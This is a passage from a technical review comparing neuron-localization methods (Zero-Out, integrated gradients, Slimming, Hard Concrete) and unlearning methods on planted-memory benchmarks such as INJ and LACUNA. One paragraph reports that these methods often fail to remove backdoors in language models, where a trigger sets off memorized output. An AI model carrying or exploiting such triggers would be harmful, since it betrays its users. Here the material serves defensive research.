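INJ and the design of Lee and colleagues support the causal claim that training on the new text changed the model in the listed weights, and that restoring those weights undoes the change. LACUNA supports a weaker version. Its masks identify the weights that learned directly from each group's personal data, but ordinary text changed the whole model at the same time, so restoring one group's weights would not recover the model that training without that group would have produced. None of the three designs shows that every listed weight stores part of the text, or that recall depends only on the listed weights.

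A high score is therefore good evidence that a method can find where a recent change was written. A low score is harder to interpret, because some of the missed neurons may be idle and some of the picks counted as wrong may be frozen neurons that are necessary for recall. Comparisons between methods are more reliable than individual scores, since the idle vectors and the limit on how many neurons a method can name per layer are the same for every method. Comparisons are less reliable when one method responds to a side effect of planting, such as longer value vectors, and another does not.

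## How the tested localization methods work

Chang and colleagues tested five localization methods, all of which score the neurons in the feed-forward blocks. They ran the methods on the sentences they had planted and, in a companion test called DEL, on texts that models had memorized in ordinary training. In DEL, they ablated the neurons each method picked and measured how much of the text the model lost.

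Three of the methods, Zero-Out, Slimming and Hard Concrete, use a loss ℓ to measure how well the model recalls the text. This is the same loss used for planting, averaged over only the text's continuation.

Chang and colleagues rank neurons within each layer because all five methods gave higher scores to the bottom layers. When the researchers ranked neurons across the whole model, the methods picked hardly any from the upper layers. In the smallest GPT-2, with sentences planted in 1% of the value vectors, this ranking cut the recall of integrated gradients from 20.5% to 10.3%, but that of Hard Concrete only from 49.5% to 46.6%.

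### Zero-Out

Zero-Out sets one neuron to zero, runs the model on the text again, records how much the loss rises, and restores the neuron before going on to the next. The score of neuron i is

Aᵢ = ℓ(without neuron i) − ℓ

Zero-Out is the most direct of the five methods and by far the slowest. Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers of 16,384 neurons, so a single text requires more than 524,000 runs. On one graphics card, these runs took Chang and colleagues about 8.5 hours for a text with an opening of 32 tokens and a continuation of 48. Scoring the 500 texts in their DEL test set would have taken nearly six months, so they did not test Zero-Out on that model.

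The score also depends on what the rest of the model does while the neuron is off. If another neuron can do the same job, the loss hardly rises and both neurons look unimportant. If recall instead needs two neurons together, removing either one may destroy it, and each neuron then gets nearly all the credit.

Zero may also be an unusual value for some neurons. Suppose a neuron has an activation of about 2 on every text, and later layers have adjusted to that. Setting the activation to zero would damage the model's output even though the activation carries no information about the text. Researchers sometimes replace the activation with its average instead, an option that Chang and colleagues mentioned but did not test.

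### Activations

The Activations method needs only one run of the model and no gradients, and takes about 0.3 seconds. The score is the size of what the neuron adds to the running state, averaged over the T tokens of the continuation:

Aᵢ = (1/T) · Σ |hᵢ,ₜ| · ‖vᵢ‖, summed from t = 1 to T

Here hᵢ,ₜ is the activation of neuron i when the model predicts token t, and ‖vᵢ‖ is the length of its value vector. If a neuron has activations of 0.5 and −1.5 on a two-token continuation and its value vector has length 4, its score is (0.5 + 1.5)/2 × 4 = 4.

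The formula includes neither the correct token nor the model's prediction, so a value vector that makes the correct token more likely gets the same score as one of equal size that makes it less likely. Two large contributions that cancel each other out also both score high. The most likely failure is that the method picks neurons that are strongly active on almost any text, for instance because they respond to commas. The formula doesn't compare each neuron's activation with its average on other texts, which would remove some of these neurons.

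### Integrated gradients

Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients to find their knowledge neurons. The method measures how the probability of the correct token changes as a layer's activations grow from zero to their actual values, and divides the change among the neurons.

A single gradient at the actual activations would take less compute, but it works badly on text the model knows well. When a token's probability is close to 100%, a small change to any neuron hardly affects that probability. If the model is choosing between two words, the slope of the probability is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 50% and less than 0.05 when P is 95%. INJ trains each copy until the correct tokens have an average probability of about 95%, so almost every neuron would seem to have little effect.

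Let h be the full list of activations in one layer at one position, and P(z) the probability of the correct token when z replaces that list. The score of neuron i for that token is

IGᵢ = hᵢ · ∫ ∂P(αh)/∂hᵢ dα, from α = 0 to α = 1

Every neuron in the layer has zero activation at α = 0, half its normal activation at α = 0.5, and its full normal activation at α = 1. The method adds up the slopes along the way, including those where the probability is still rising, and then averages the scores over the continuation. Unlike Activations, it gives a negative score to a neuron that lowers the probability of the right word.

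The scores for one token also have a useful total. Adding them up over all neurons in a layer gives

Σ IGᵢ = P(h) − P(0)

because the sum of the slopes, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, is the rate at which P changes with α. If silencing the layer lowers the probability from 95% to 35%, the neurons share a total of 0.60 between them.

Programs approximate the integral with a sum over a fixed number of steps. Chang and colleagues used 20 steps and found no improvement from using more, up to 300. Applied as written, the formula requires 20 gradients for every layer and every token, or about 31,000 for a 48-token continuation in Pythia-6.9B. The calculation took about 43 minutes.

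One weakness is that the model seldom or never runs with a layer at half strength in normal use, so the slopes there may be weak evidence of how it normally recalls the text. Another is that the path changes only one layer while all the others keep working. If a later layer can supply the missing word without the tested layer, P(0) is already high, which leaves only a small total to divide among the tested layer's neurons.

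### Slimming

Slimming comes from network pruning, where engineers shrink a model by removing parts it doesn't need. Chang and colleagues adapted it to look for a small set of neurons that can keep the loss low on one text.

The method multiplies each neuron's activation by a mask value mᵢ between 0 and 1. All the mask values start at 1, which leaves the model as it was. Training then adjusts the mask, with the model's own weights frozen, to minimize

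ℓ(m) + λ · Σ |mᵢ|

where ℓ(m) is the loss with the mask in place. The sum is known as an L1 penalty, and λ sets how much it counts. The penalty lowers every mask value, while the loss keeps up those that recall needs. A neuron that makes no difference to the text has nothing to hold its value up, so it drifts towards zero. After training, a neuron's mask value is its score.

The calculation takes about 12 seconds because it trains all the mask values at once and doesn't change the model's billions of weights. It also tests neurons in combination, since the loss at each step depends on the whole mask.

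Its main weakness comes from the L1 penalty, which is proportional to each mask value. Lowering a value from 1 to 0.5 reduces the penalty as much as lowering it from 0.5 to 0. Chang and colleagues found that most neurons' mask values tend to end up between 0 and 1.

This is a problem because ablation switches some neurons fully off and leaves the others fully on. Suppose the mask holds one neuron at 0.9 and ten others at 0.3, and the model can still recite the text. If researchers switch off only the neuron at 0.9, the other ten return to full strength, more than three times what they had during training. That may well be enough to restore the text, and researchers can't tell from the mask values whether it will be.

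### Hard Concrete

Hard Concrete keeps the idea of a learned mask but makes most of its values exactly 0 or 1. A plain on-off switch would have no useful gradient, because a small change in its setting usually changes nothing. Hard Concrete therefore draws each mask value at random and learns a positive number aᵢ that controls the odds. For each neuron, a draw works as follows:

1. Draw a number u evenly from between 0 and 1.
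2. Compute m̂ᵢ = S((log(u / (1 − u)) + log aᵢ) / β), where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
3. Stretch the result to run from −0.1 to 1.1, by computing 1.2 · m̂ᵢ − 0.1.
4. Replace anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The result is the mask value mᵢ.

The temperature β controls how sharply the draws separate toward 0 and 1. With a = 1 and β = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.9 gives m̂ = 0.988, which stretches to 1.085 and becomes exactly 1. A draw of u = 0.05 becomes exactly 0, and u = 0.6 becomes 0.73. About 46% of draws are exactly 0 or 1 with these settings, and lowering β to 0.1 raises that to about 88%. Raising a to 10 at β = 0.5 makes 75% of draws exactly 1 and only 3% exactly 0.

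Only u is random, and the rest is a formula containing aᵢ. Training can therefore compute how the loss would change if aᵢ rose slightly, at least for draws that land between 0 and 1. If β were zero, every draw would be exactly 0 or 1, and this gradient would disappear.

The penalty changes too. Training minimizes ℓ(m) + λR, where

R = Σ S(log aᵢ − β · log(0.1 / 1.1))

Each term is the probability that a neuron's mask value is above zero, so R is the expected number of active neurons. This is an L0 penalty, so a neuron with a mask value of 0.3 adds as much to it as one with a value of 1, and lowering a mask value without bringing it to zero does not reduce the penalty. A neuron's final score is S(log aᵢ), which equals aᵢ / (1 + aᵢ).

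The draws also make training more like the later test. Each draw turns many neurons fully off or fully on, so the loss stays low only if a set of neurons can support recall under those conditions. Hard Concrete takes about a minute per text and scores best overall in both INJ and DEL.

Slimming and Hard Concrete are both sensitive to their settings. Chang and colleagues used five texts held out of the test to choose λ, the learning rate and the length of training for each model, as well as β and the starting value of a for Hard Concrete. In INJ, they know where those five texts are in the model. Someone looking for a phone number in an ordinary model has no such examples and would have to judge the settings another way, such as by how much of the number the model loses after ablation.

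Training also differs from DEL in a way that near-binary values do not fix. The mask is trained to keep the important neurons and switch off the rest, but DEL does the reverse. Other neurons may also be enough for recall, so switching off the set that the mask keeps may not prevent it.

### Two neurons that can replace each other

A small example shows how the methods differ. Suppose the model has to choose between the right word and a wrong one, and two neurons store the right word. With m₁ and m₂ as their mask values, the log-odds of the right word are

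−5 + 10m₁ + 10m₂

Either neuron alone is enough for the model to predict the right word. With both on, the log-odds are 15 and the loss is practically zero. With one on, the log-odds are 5, the model still gives the right word a probability of 99.3%, and the loss is 0.0067. With both off, the probability falls to 0.7% and the loss rises to 5.0067.

Zero-Out removes one neuron at a time. Removing either of the two neurons alone raises the loss by 0.0067, so their scores add up to about 0.013, but removing both together raises it by 5. An unrelated neuron that raises the loss by 0.05 when removed, perhaps because some other word in the sentence becomes less likely, would rank above both.

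The scores from integrated gradients depend on whether the two neurons share a layer. If they do, the method scales both activations up from zero together, and the probability rises from 0.7% to almost 100%. Each neuron gets half of that rise, or about 0.50. If they are in different layers and neither affects the other's activation, one stays fully on while the method tests the other. The probability then starts at 99.3%, so each neuron scores about 0.007.

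Slimming adjusts both masks together. With λ = 0.1 it minimizes

log(1 + e^(5 − 10(m₁ + m₂))) + 0.1 · (m₁ + m₂)

Only the sum of the two masks matters, and the minimum is where that sum is about 0.96. Both masks start at 1 and decrease at the same rate, so each stops at about 0.48. The mask of a neuron with no effect on the text falls to zero, so both storing neurons stand out.

With an L0 penalty of 0.1 per active neuron, the total loss is 0.200 if the mask keeps both neurons, about 0.107 if it keeps one, and 5.007 if it keeps neither. The best mask therefore keeps only one. Hard Concrete's random draws eventually break the tie, leaving one neuron with a high score and the other with a low one. If training stops earlier, both may still score high.

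The table gives these scores along with the time each method took on one text in Pythia-6.9B. Each method has its own scale, so the scores can only be compared within a row.

| Method | Time for one text | Scores if the neurons share a layer | Scores if they are in different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-Out | 8.5 hours | 0.007 and 0.007 | 0.007 and 0.007 |
| Activations | 0.3 seconds | Same as if each were alone | Same as if each were alone |
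| Integrated gradients | 43 minutes | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.007 and 0.007 |
| Slimming | 12 seconds | 0.48 and 0.48 | 0.48 and 0.48 |
| Hard Concrete | 1 minute | One high, one low | One high, one low |

If an experimenter had planted the word in both neurons, Hard Concrete could find just one and get a recall of 50%. In DEL, switching off that neuron would leave the other intact, and the model would still give the right word 99.3% of the time. So a joint mask avoids Zero-Out's worst error but may still miss a spare copy.

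Real models seem to have interactions of this kind. Zero-Out scores each neuron by ablating it, and DEL also tests neurons by ablation, yet Zero-Out was not the best method on DEL at erasing the target text. Chang and colleagues infer that the effect of removing single neurons does not reliably predict the effect of removing many. They believe the two mask methods do better because they consider many neurons at once, while the others consider each one individually. That description does not quite fit integrated gradients, which scales a whole layer together, and the example suggests that it mainly misses redundancy between layers.

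### How three removal methods choose where to act

All five methods use only the text they are trying to locate. A neuron needed for English grammar can therefore score high, because without it the model would fail on this sentence and every other. People removing knowledge have a strong reason to avoid such neurons, so some removal methods compare the forget set with the retain set before choosing what to change.

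MemFlex is a removal method by Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *To Forget or Not?*, who wanted a model to forget, for example, where J.K. Rowling lives but still know what she wrote. It chooses where to act in four steps:

1. Replace the correct answer to a question in the forget set with a random one, and compute the gradient of the loss.
2. Repeat this five times and average the results, which gives the forget gradient g_F.
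3. Do the same for the retain set to get the retain gradient g_R.
4. Select each module, meaning a whole block of weights, for which cos(g_F, g_R) < μ and the average size of the entries in g_F is greater than τ.

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A low cosine suggests that training can change the model's answer about the address without disturbing its answers about the books. The size condition selects modules where forgetting requires a large change. MemFlex then trains only the selected modules.

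A large gradient towards a random answer shows where a small change would strongly affect the output, but the true answer may be stored somewhere else. The method is also coarse, and Tian and colleagues suggest extending it from modules to individual neurons. Lee and colleagues did something similar to compare it with other methods, applying the two conditions to each value vector. They set μ to 0.95, which excludes only vectors whose two gradients are within about 18 degrees of each other, and adjusted τ so that about 10% of the vectors passed.

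WAGLE, by Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, scores single weights. It starts from the question of how much the forget loss, which falls as the model forgets, would change if one weight became slightly larger and the model then readjusted to keep its performance on the retain set. After several approximations, the score of weight θᵢ is

Sᵢ = θᵢ · fᵢ − (1/γ) · rᵢ · fᵢ

where fᵢ and rᵢ are the gradients of the forget loss and the retain loss for that weight. The first term estimates the effect of scaling the weight, and engineers use the same quantity in pruning. The second is a correction for the retain set, and γ stands for how sharply the retain loss curves. WAGLE ranks the weights by the absolute value of Sᵢ and lets a removal method change only those at the top. Calculating the scores for a model of 7 billion weights took about 4 minutes, compared with 30 minutes for the removal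 itself.

The ranking depends heavily on γ. Jia and colleagues set it to 10⁻⁶ for the invented authors in TOFU and to 10⁴ for removing the Harry Potter books. At the smaller value, the correction for a weight of 0.01 is larger than the first term whenever the retain gradient exceeds 10⁻⁸. The approximations are also rough, since a model that could readjust perfectly would undo the change to the weight.

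WAGLE also worked best when it selected 80% to 95% of the weights. A selection that large mainly identifies which weights to leave alone and does not narrow down where the knowledge is. Lee and colleagues again adapted the method to value vectors, averaging the scores of the weights in each vector. Positive and negative scores can cancel in this average, whereas the original method ranks each weight by the absolute value of its score. They acknowledge that their versions of MemFlex and WAGLE may not reflect the original designs, and repeated part of their experiment with WAGLE's scores for single weights.

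*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) follows ROME in editing the matrix V in layers that causal tracing has picked out, and does not look for the location of each fact. When Boglioni and colleagues used AlphaEdit to remove planted details in LACUNA, they targeted early-to-middle layers based on the finding by Fang and colleagues, without running causal tracing on their own models.

What AlphaEdit adds is a limit on the direction of the change. Let the columns of K be the hidden activations for facts the model should keep, which Fang and colleagues estimate from 100,000 facts taken from Wikipedia. They multiply the proposed change Δ by a matrix P, chosen so that PK = 0. The new outputs for those facts are then

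(V + ΔP)K = VK + ΔPK = VK

which is what they were before. In practice the equality is only approximate, because few directions are completely unused and the method treats those below a small threshold as free.

This protects other facts but does not pick out particular weights. The change ΔP usually alters nearly every entry in the matrix a little. AlphaEdit cannot change many of the planted weights in LACUNA because they are in attention blocks or in layers it does not edit. Within the matrices it does edit, the formula does not distinguish a planted weight from its neighbours.

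## How the methods rank when the answer is known

In INJ, experimenters score a localization method by counting how many of the planted neurons it selects. The score depends heavily on how many neurons the method is allowed to select.

### Recall and precision

Chang and colleagues use a measure called Recall@k%. Let Γ be the set of planted neurons in one copy of a model, and Γ̂ the set a method names when it takes the top k% of every layer. Then

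Recall@k% = |Γ ∩ Γ̂| / |Γ|

where the bars stand for the number of neurons in a set. The published scores are averages over the sentences.

Planting a sentence in 0.1% of the smallest GPT-2's neurons uses about 37 of them. At k = 0.1%, Hard Concrete has a recall of 56.4%, or about 21 of the 37. At k = 0.5%, its recall rises to 93.7%, or about 35 of the 37, but it selects about 184 neurons, and roughly 149 are wrong.

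Precision is the share of named neurons that are correct. It counts the same correct neurons as recall but divides by the length of the method's list, so if r% of the neurons are planted,

precision = recall × r / k

At k = 0.5%, Hard Concrete has a recall of 93.7%, so its precision is 93.7% × 0.1 / 0.5, or about 19%. This is close to the maximum of 20% for a list five times as long as the planted set. When k equals r, recall and precision are equal. Random guessing has an average precision of r% at any k.

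A long list can still be a problem for anyone who wants to act on it. When a sentence is planted in 1% of Pythia-6.9B's neurons, Hard Concrete at k = 5% finds about 4,000 of the 5,243 planted neurons. Its full list has about 26,200 neurons, so retraining all of them would change more than five other neurons for every planted one. INJ also sets k at one, two or five times the planted share, which nobody knows in an ordinary model.

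### The ceiling on recall

Even a perfect method misses some planted neurons when k equals r, because it selects the same number of neurons in every layer and the planted neurons are spread unevenly across layers.

The INJ algorithm that Chang and colleagues published pools neurons from all the layers, and their appendix confirms this. Boglioni and colleagues instead describe INJ as selecting a percentage of neurons per layer, which would spread the selected neurons evenly and remove the ceiling.

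Suppose a model has L layers and N planted neurons, and the method names c neurons per layer. If X is the number of planted neurons in a layer, the method can find at most min(X, c) of them there, so the highest possible average recall is

(L / N) · E[min(X, c)]

where E stands for the average over random draws. In the smallest GPT-2 with 0.1% planted, L is 12, N is 37 and c is 3. Each planted neuron has a 1 in 12 chance of being in a given layer. The layer then has no planted neurons with a probability of 4%, one with 13%, two with 22%, and three or more with 61%. The average of min(X, 3) is

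0.134 × 1 + 0.220 × 2 + 0.606 × 3 ≈ 2.39

Over 12 layers, a perfect method would find 28.7 of the 37 neurons, or about 78%. If it can name six neurons per layer, this maximum rises to about 99%. Part of Hard Concrete's improvement from 56.4% at k = 0.1% to 79.6% at k = 0.2% may therefore come from the higher maximum.

The ceiling on recall is higher in larger models, because their layers have more planted neurons and the number per layer varies less relative to its average. In Pythia-6.9B with 0.1% of neurons planted, the ceiling is about 89%. Hard Concrete's recall there is 46.4%, which is 52% of the ceiling, compared with 73% of the ceiling in the smallest GPT-2. So the methods lose more accuracy on larger models than the raw scores suggest.

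### The scores

The first table gives each method's recall, in percent, when k equals the planted share. The ceilings in the last column follow from the formula above. Random guessing would score 1.0% when the planted share is 1% and 0.1% when it is 0.1%.

| Model | Planted share | Hard Concrete | Slimming | Zero-Out | Integrated gradients | Activations | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
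| GPT-2, 124M | 1% | 49.5 | 48.1 | 24.9 | 20.5 | 3.0 | 92 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | 1% | 29.7 | 19.3 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 95 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1% | 34.3 | 37.0 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 7.8 | 96 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1% | 36.8 | 39.9 | not run | 12.8 | 7.9 | 97 |
| GPT-2, 124M | 0.1% | 56.4 | 58.9 | 54.1 | 53.5 | 11.1 | 78 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | 0.1% | 47.5 | 35.4 | 14.3 | 13.8 | 7.5 | 81 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.1% | 48.5 | 48.3 | 16.5 | 18.0 | 21.6 | 87 |
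| Pythia-6.9B | 0.1% | 46.4 | 48.5 | not run | 29.3 | 34.0 | 89 |

The second table gives recall when a method is allowed to select five times as many neurons as the planted set contains. The highest possible recall is then practically 100%, and random guessing would score 5.0% or 0.5%.

| Model | Planted share | Hard Concrete | Slimming | Zero-Out | Integrated gradients | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
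| GPT-2, 124M | 1% | 87.4 | 80.7 | 53.8 | 49.9 | 13.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | 1% | 48.1 | 41.1 | 13.7 | 13.3 | 12.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1% | 72.1 | 61.5 | 21.4 | 23.9 | 30.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1% | 76.4 | 66.5 | not run | 27.2 | 27.3 |
| GPT-2, 124M | 0.1% | 93.7 | 94.4 | 90.9 | 84.8 | 51.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | 0.1% | 68.0 | 69.5 | 31.9 | 29.7 | 30.6 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.1% | 86.7 | 73.9 | 26.6 | 30.2 | 52.5 |
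| Pythia-6.9B | 0.1% | 82.3 | 71.0 | not run | 39.6 | 59.5 |

Chang and colleagues also report recall at twice the planted share. With four models, two planted shares and three values of k, this makes 24 settings. Every method they ran beats random guessing in all 24. The weakest result, from Activations on GPT-2 XL with 1% planted, is about twice chance. Hard Concrete and Slimming, the two methods adapted from pruning, beat the other three in every setting, often with at least twice the recall.

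Chang and colleagues used one-tailed paired t-tests to check whether the two pruning-based methods' lead over integrated gradients could be due to chance. For each pruning-based method, they subtracted integrated gradients' recall from the method's recall on each sentence and tested whether the average difference was reliably above zero. Because they tested in 24 settings, they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 24, so a result counted as significant only if its p-value was below about 0.002.

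The pruning-based methods passed in 47 of 48 comparisons. The exception was Hard Concrete on the smallest GPT-2 with 0.1% planted and k = 0.1%. It still led integrated gradients there, by 56.4% to 53.5% (p = 0.006).

These tests cover variation between sentences and between random sets of planted neurons, but not between models (there are only four, from two families) or between settings for the pruning-based methods. Chang and colleagues don't report tests of Hard Concrete against Slimming, or of Zero-Out against integrated gradients, so the p-values don't support a full ranking.

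### Why the pruning-based methods lead

Chang and colleagues attribute the lead to the joint training of the masks, which takes many neurons into account at once.

The scores fit this explanation fairly well, especially when compared by the number of planted neurons. With 37 planted neurons in the smallest GPT-2, Zero-Out scores 54.1%, almost as high as Hard Concrete's 56.4%. In GPT-2 XL, it scores 14.3% against 47.5% with 307 planted neurons, and 4.1% against 29.7% with 3,072. Removing one of 37 neurons that a sentence depends on probably does noticeable damage, but removing one of thousands hardly changes the loss, so Zero-Out can barely distinguish a planted neuron from an unrelated one.

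A mathematical result in *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) suggests the same conclusion. The paper proposes a new mask-learning method and proves that, after one step of plain gradient descent, the method's scores match a version of integrated gradients on average. Any advantage over that version must therefore come from later steps, when training adjusts each component's score in response to a mask that has already changed. The proof is about this new method, so it is only suggestive for Hard Concrete and Slimming.

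Tuning on five held-out texts may also explain part of the pruning-based methods' lead. Zero-Out and Activations have no settings to tune, and integrated gradients has only its number of steps. But tuning probably can't account for all of a gap as large as 47.5% against 14.3%.

### Whether there is one stable order

Chang and colleagues report that INJ and DEL rank the five methods in the same order. The INJ order must come from some kind of average, because no single order holds across all the settings. Over the six rows of the first table that include Zero-Out, average recall is 44.3% for Hard Concrete, 41.2% for Slimming, 20.8% for Zero-Out, 20.3% for integrated gradients and 8.9% for Activations.

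It is uncertain whether Hard Concrete or Slimming ranks first. Hard Concrete beats Slimming in 15 of the 24 settings, loses in eight, and ties in one. When k equals the planted share, each wins four of the eight settings. Hard Concrete's average in that table is higher only when GPT-2 XL is included. Without that model, Slimming averages 46.8% and Hard Concrete 45.3%.

Some of Slimming's wins held up when Chang and colleagues reran the test on the smallest GPT-2 with 0.1% planted. At k = 0.1%, Slimming led 59.6% to 57.9% with new random sets of neurons and 59.2% to 58.3% with more sentences.

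The ranking also depends on how many neurons a method may select. When the limit is five times the size of the planted set, Hard Concrete ranks first in six of eight cases, by more than ten points on Pythia-2.8B. This is possibly because its near-binary mask values separate useful neurons from useless ones but barely distinguish among the useful ones, which would matter most on a short list. Arora and colleagues describe a related limitation: most mask-learning methods require training additional masks to compare sets of different sizes, while other methods produce one ordering that works for every size.

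Zero-Out and integrated gradients score close to each other throughout. Zero-Out scores higher in 10 of the 18 settings where Chang and colleagues ran both, integrated gradients scores higher in 7, and they tie in 1. The result depends mostly on the model. Zero-Out scores higher in all six settings on the smallest GPT-2, and integrated gradients does in all six on Pythia-2.8B. Zero-Out has no score on Pythia-6.9B, so its rank is based on three models.

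Activations does worst on average, but it beats integrated gradients in nine of the 24 settings, including all six on the Pythia models with 0.1% planted. On Pythia-6.9B at k = 0.5%, it scores 59.5%, compared with 39.6% for integrated gradients. Activations therefore doesn't always rank last, though planting may have helped it by lengthening the planted value vectors.

The ranking also changes when a method can pick from anywhere in the model, which removes the ceiling. The next table shows recall at k = 0.1% with 0.1% planted, giving the per-layer score first and the whole-model score second.

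| Method | GPT-2, 124M | GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4 → 51.2 | 47.5 → 49.8 | 46.4 → 28.7 |
| Slimming | 58.9 → 62.7 | 35.4 → 18.1 | 48.5 → 39.1 |
| Zero-Out | 54.1 → 57.4 | 14.3 → 14.7 | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5 → 36.0 | 13.8 → 2.5 | 29.3 → 19.7 |
| Activations | 11.1 → 9.0 | 7.5 → 3.5 | 34.0 → 21.2 |

On the smallest GPT-2, Zero-Out moves ahead of Hard Concrete. On GPT-2 XL, Slimming loses about half its recall and Hard Concrete improves slightly, while on Pythia-6.9B Hard Concrete loses more than Slimming. Both pruning-based methods beat integrated gradients in all 24 settings with either way of picking, but the full order changes between the two ways, although Chang and colleagues consider the ranking consistent.

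INJ therefore strongly supports ranking Hard Concrete and Slimming above the other three methods, but only weakly supports any order within either group. Either of the two leading methods is reasonable for a short list. Slimming is about five times faster, while Hard Concrete is better if a longer list with many wrong neurons is acceptable. In the larger models, neither method finds most of the planted neurons without also naming at least as many others.

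### Later tests and new methods

No other group appears to have rerun INJ or published scores for a new method on it. Chang and colleagues' released code also runs the localization methods, so adding another should not be very difficult. In LACUNA, the nearest successor, Boglioni and colleagues test removal methods but not the five localization methods.

Researchers have used some of the same methods on TinyMem, a collection of small models that memorize training data. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) introduced TinyMem to compare 17 ways of reducing memorization. It found that removing memorized data after training worked much better than fine-tuning the trained model or trying to prevent memorization during training. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) used TinyMem to compare a new removal method with several others, including Hard Concrete, Slimming, Activations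 and Zero-Out.

Hard Concrete, Slimming and Activations suppressed memorization in some of these models, but they also substantially reduced accuracy, particularly on mathematical tasks. They did much worse on backdoors, where a trigger in the input sets off the memorized output. In the language models with backdoors, all four methods often left memorization at 100%, so the methods that lead INJ had no clear advantage there. This does not contradict their INJ scores, because TinyMem has no ground-truth weights and the comparison measures removal rather than recall. The comparison also comes from a paper proposing a competing method, and Hard Concrete and Slimming can do badly if their settings don't suit the model.

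The rank of integrated gradients in INJ may also depend on the version used. The original method only attributed outputs to inputs, so researchers have developed versions that work inside a model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists several. One changes the internal activations directly, as INJ's does. Another, conductance, gradually changes the model's input and measures how much of the effect passes through each internal component. Conductance changes all the layers together, so it might find planted neurons that INJ's version misses because another layer can compensate for them. INJ's scores cover only one version, and other gradient methods could do better or worse.

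The method of Arora and colleagues, Matryoshka Attribution, looks like a good candidate for INJ because it learns a single order for lists of any length. At each training step it does the following:

1. Draw a budget k at random, between one and one less than the number of components.
2. Turn the components' current scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to k.
3. Run the model with each component mixed with its value on a second input. A mask value of 1 keeps the component as it is, and 0 replaces it completely.
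4. Adjust the scores so that the model comes closer to its answer for the original input.

Because the budget keeps changing, a component scores high only if it is worth keeping even when few others remain. The method has no separate penalty for keeping too many components, so there is no λ to choose.

Arora and colleagues tested it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures how well a small set of components preserves a model's behaviour on tasks such as arithmetic. It outperformed integrated gradients and two mask-learning methods, one based on the same random masks as Hard Concrete and the other using an L1 penalty, as Slimming does. It scored 5.6 on the benchmark's official leaderboard, and the runner-up scored 1.95.

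That benchmark has no planted answer either, so a high score shows that the chosen components are enough for the task but not that the model learned the task there. INJ could test this directly, but Matryoshka Attribution uses pairs of inputs with different answers, and INJ has only one sentence per model. Experimenters would have to write a suitable second sentence or use zeros instead, and the choice might affect which neurons the method finds.

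## Whether removal methods reach the planted weights, and whether that matters

In INJ, researchers can compare a localization method's list of neurons with the planted ones. A removal method produces a changed model instead of a list, so in LACUNA, Boglioni and colleagues compare the weights the method changed with the weights that hold the planted personal data.

### How LACUNA scores a removal

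Suppose planting changed weight i by pᵢ, and a removal method then changed it by qᵢ. LACUNA includes a saved copy of the model from each stage, so anyone can compute both numbers for every weight.

Three of the six groups of invented people form the forget set and the other three form the retain set. A weight counts as ground truth if it is in the mask of any forget group, and these three masks cover about 15% of the weights available for planting. All other weights count as wrong targets, including those that hold the retained groups' details.

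Each weight then gets a score. The simplest score is the size of the removal change, |qᵢ|. Some matrices change more than others, so Boglioni and colleagues also use adjusted scores, such as the rank of |qᵢ| within its own matrix.

A weight can move a long way without undoing the planting, so another family of scores measures reversal. One of these is −pᵢqᵢ, which is positive when removal moves the weight back towards its old value. Another is the share of the planting change that removal undid:

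(|pᵢ| − |pᵢ + qᵢ|) / |pᵢ|

If planting raised a weight by 0.010 and removal lowered it by 0.004, this score is (0.010 − 0.006) / 0.010 = 0.4.

A removal method may also change certain weights a lot regardless of what it is removing. To account for this, Boglioni and colleagues run the same method on a control model with no data planted in the masked weights. The contrast score for each weight is |qᵢ| − |q′ᵢ|, where q′ᵢ is the weight's change in the control model.

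The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes the scores for the whole model in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen ground-truth weight scores higher than a randomly chosen other weight, with ties counting as half. Suppose two ground-truth weights score 5 and 3, and three other weights score 4, 1 and 0. The ground-truth weight scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A method that changed planted and other weights alike would get 0.5.

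Boglioni and colleagues compute the AUC for every score, and for a logistic regression that combines them all, and report the highest. They fit the regression on a sample of up to 2 million weights and never use it to score a weight it was fitted on. (The oracle gets no contrast scores because it has no suitable control.)

This rule favors the methods, since none can fail because of a badly chosen score. It could also inflate the results, because the highest of several near-chance AUCs tends to be above 0.5. But the inflation should be tiny, since random variation moves the AUC by only about 0.0006 in a sample of 2 million weights with 300,000 in the mask.

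### Forgetting, precision and resurfacing

Boglioni and colleagues tested two methods that choose where to act: AlphaEdit, which edits the matrix V in five early-to-middle layers, and MemFlex, which selects whole modules by comparing gradients. They also tested SimNPO, which makes no such choice and can change any weight. For a question x with an unwanted answer y of |y| tokens, SimNPO minimizes

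−(2/β) · log S(−(β/|y|) · log P(y | x) − δ)

where S is the same function as in Hard Concrete, and β and δ are settings. The gradient shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, so training eases off once the model has stopped giving it.

The oracle may change only the weights in the forget mask. Its loss is simpler:

α · ℓ(retain) − γ · ℓ(forget)

This is called gradient difference. It makes the retained answers more likely and the forgotten ones less likely, and α and γ set the balance.

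Each test covers 100 people to forget and 100 to keep. The table shows the results for e-mail addresses in OLMo2 1B. "Correct tokens" is the share of an answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the correct preceding tokens.

| Measure | AlphaEdit | MemFlex | SimNPO | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tokens, forget set (lower is better) | 63.2% | 36.8% | 17.7% | 1.6% |
| Correct tokens, retain set | 58.8% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
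| Probability of the right answer, retain set | 4.5% | 1.7% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Change on easy school science questions (ARC), in points | 0 | −6 | −18 | +2 |
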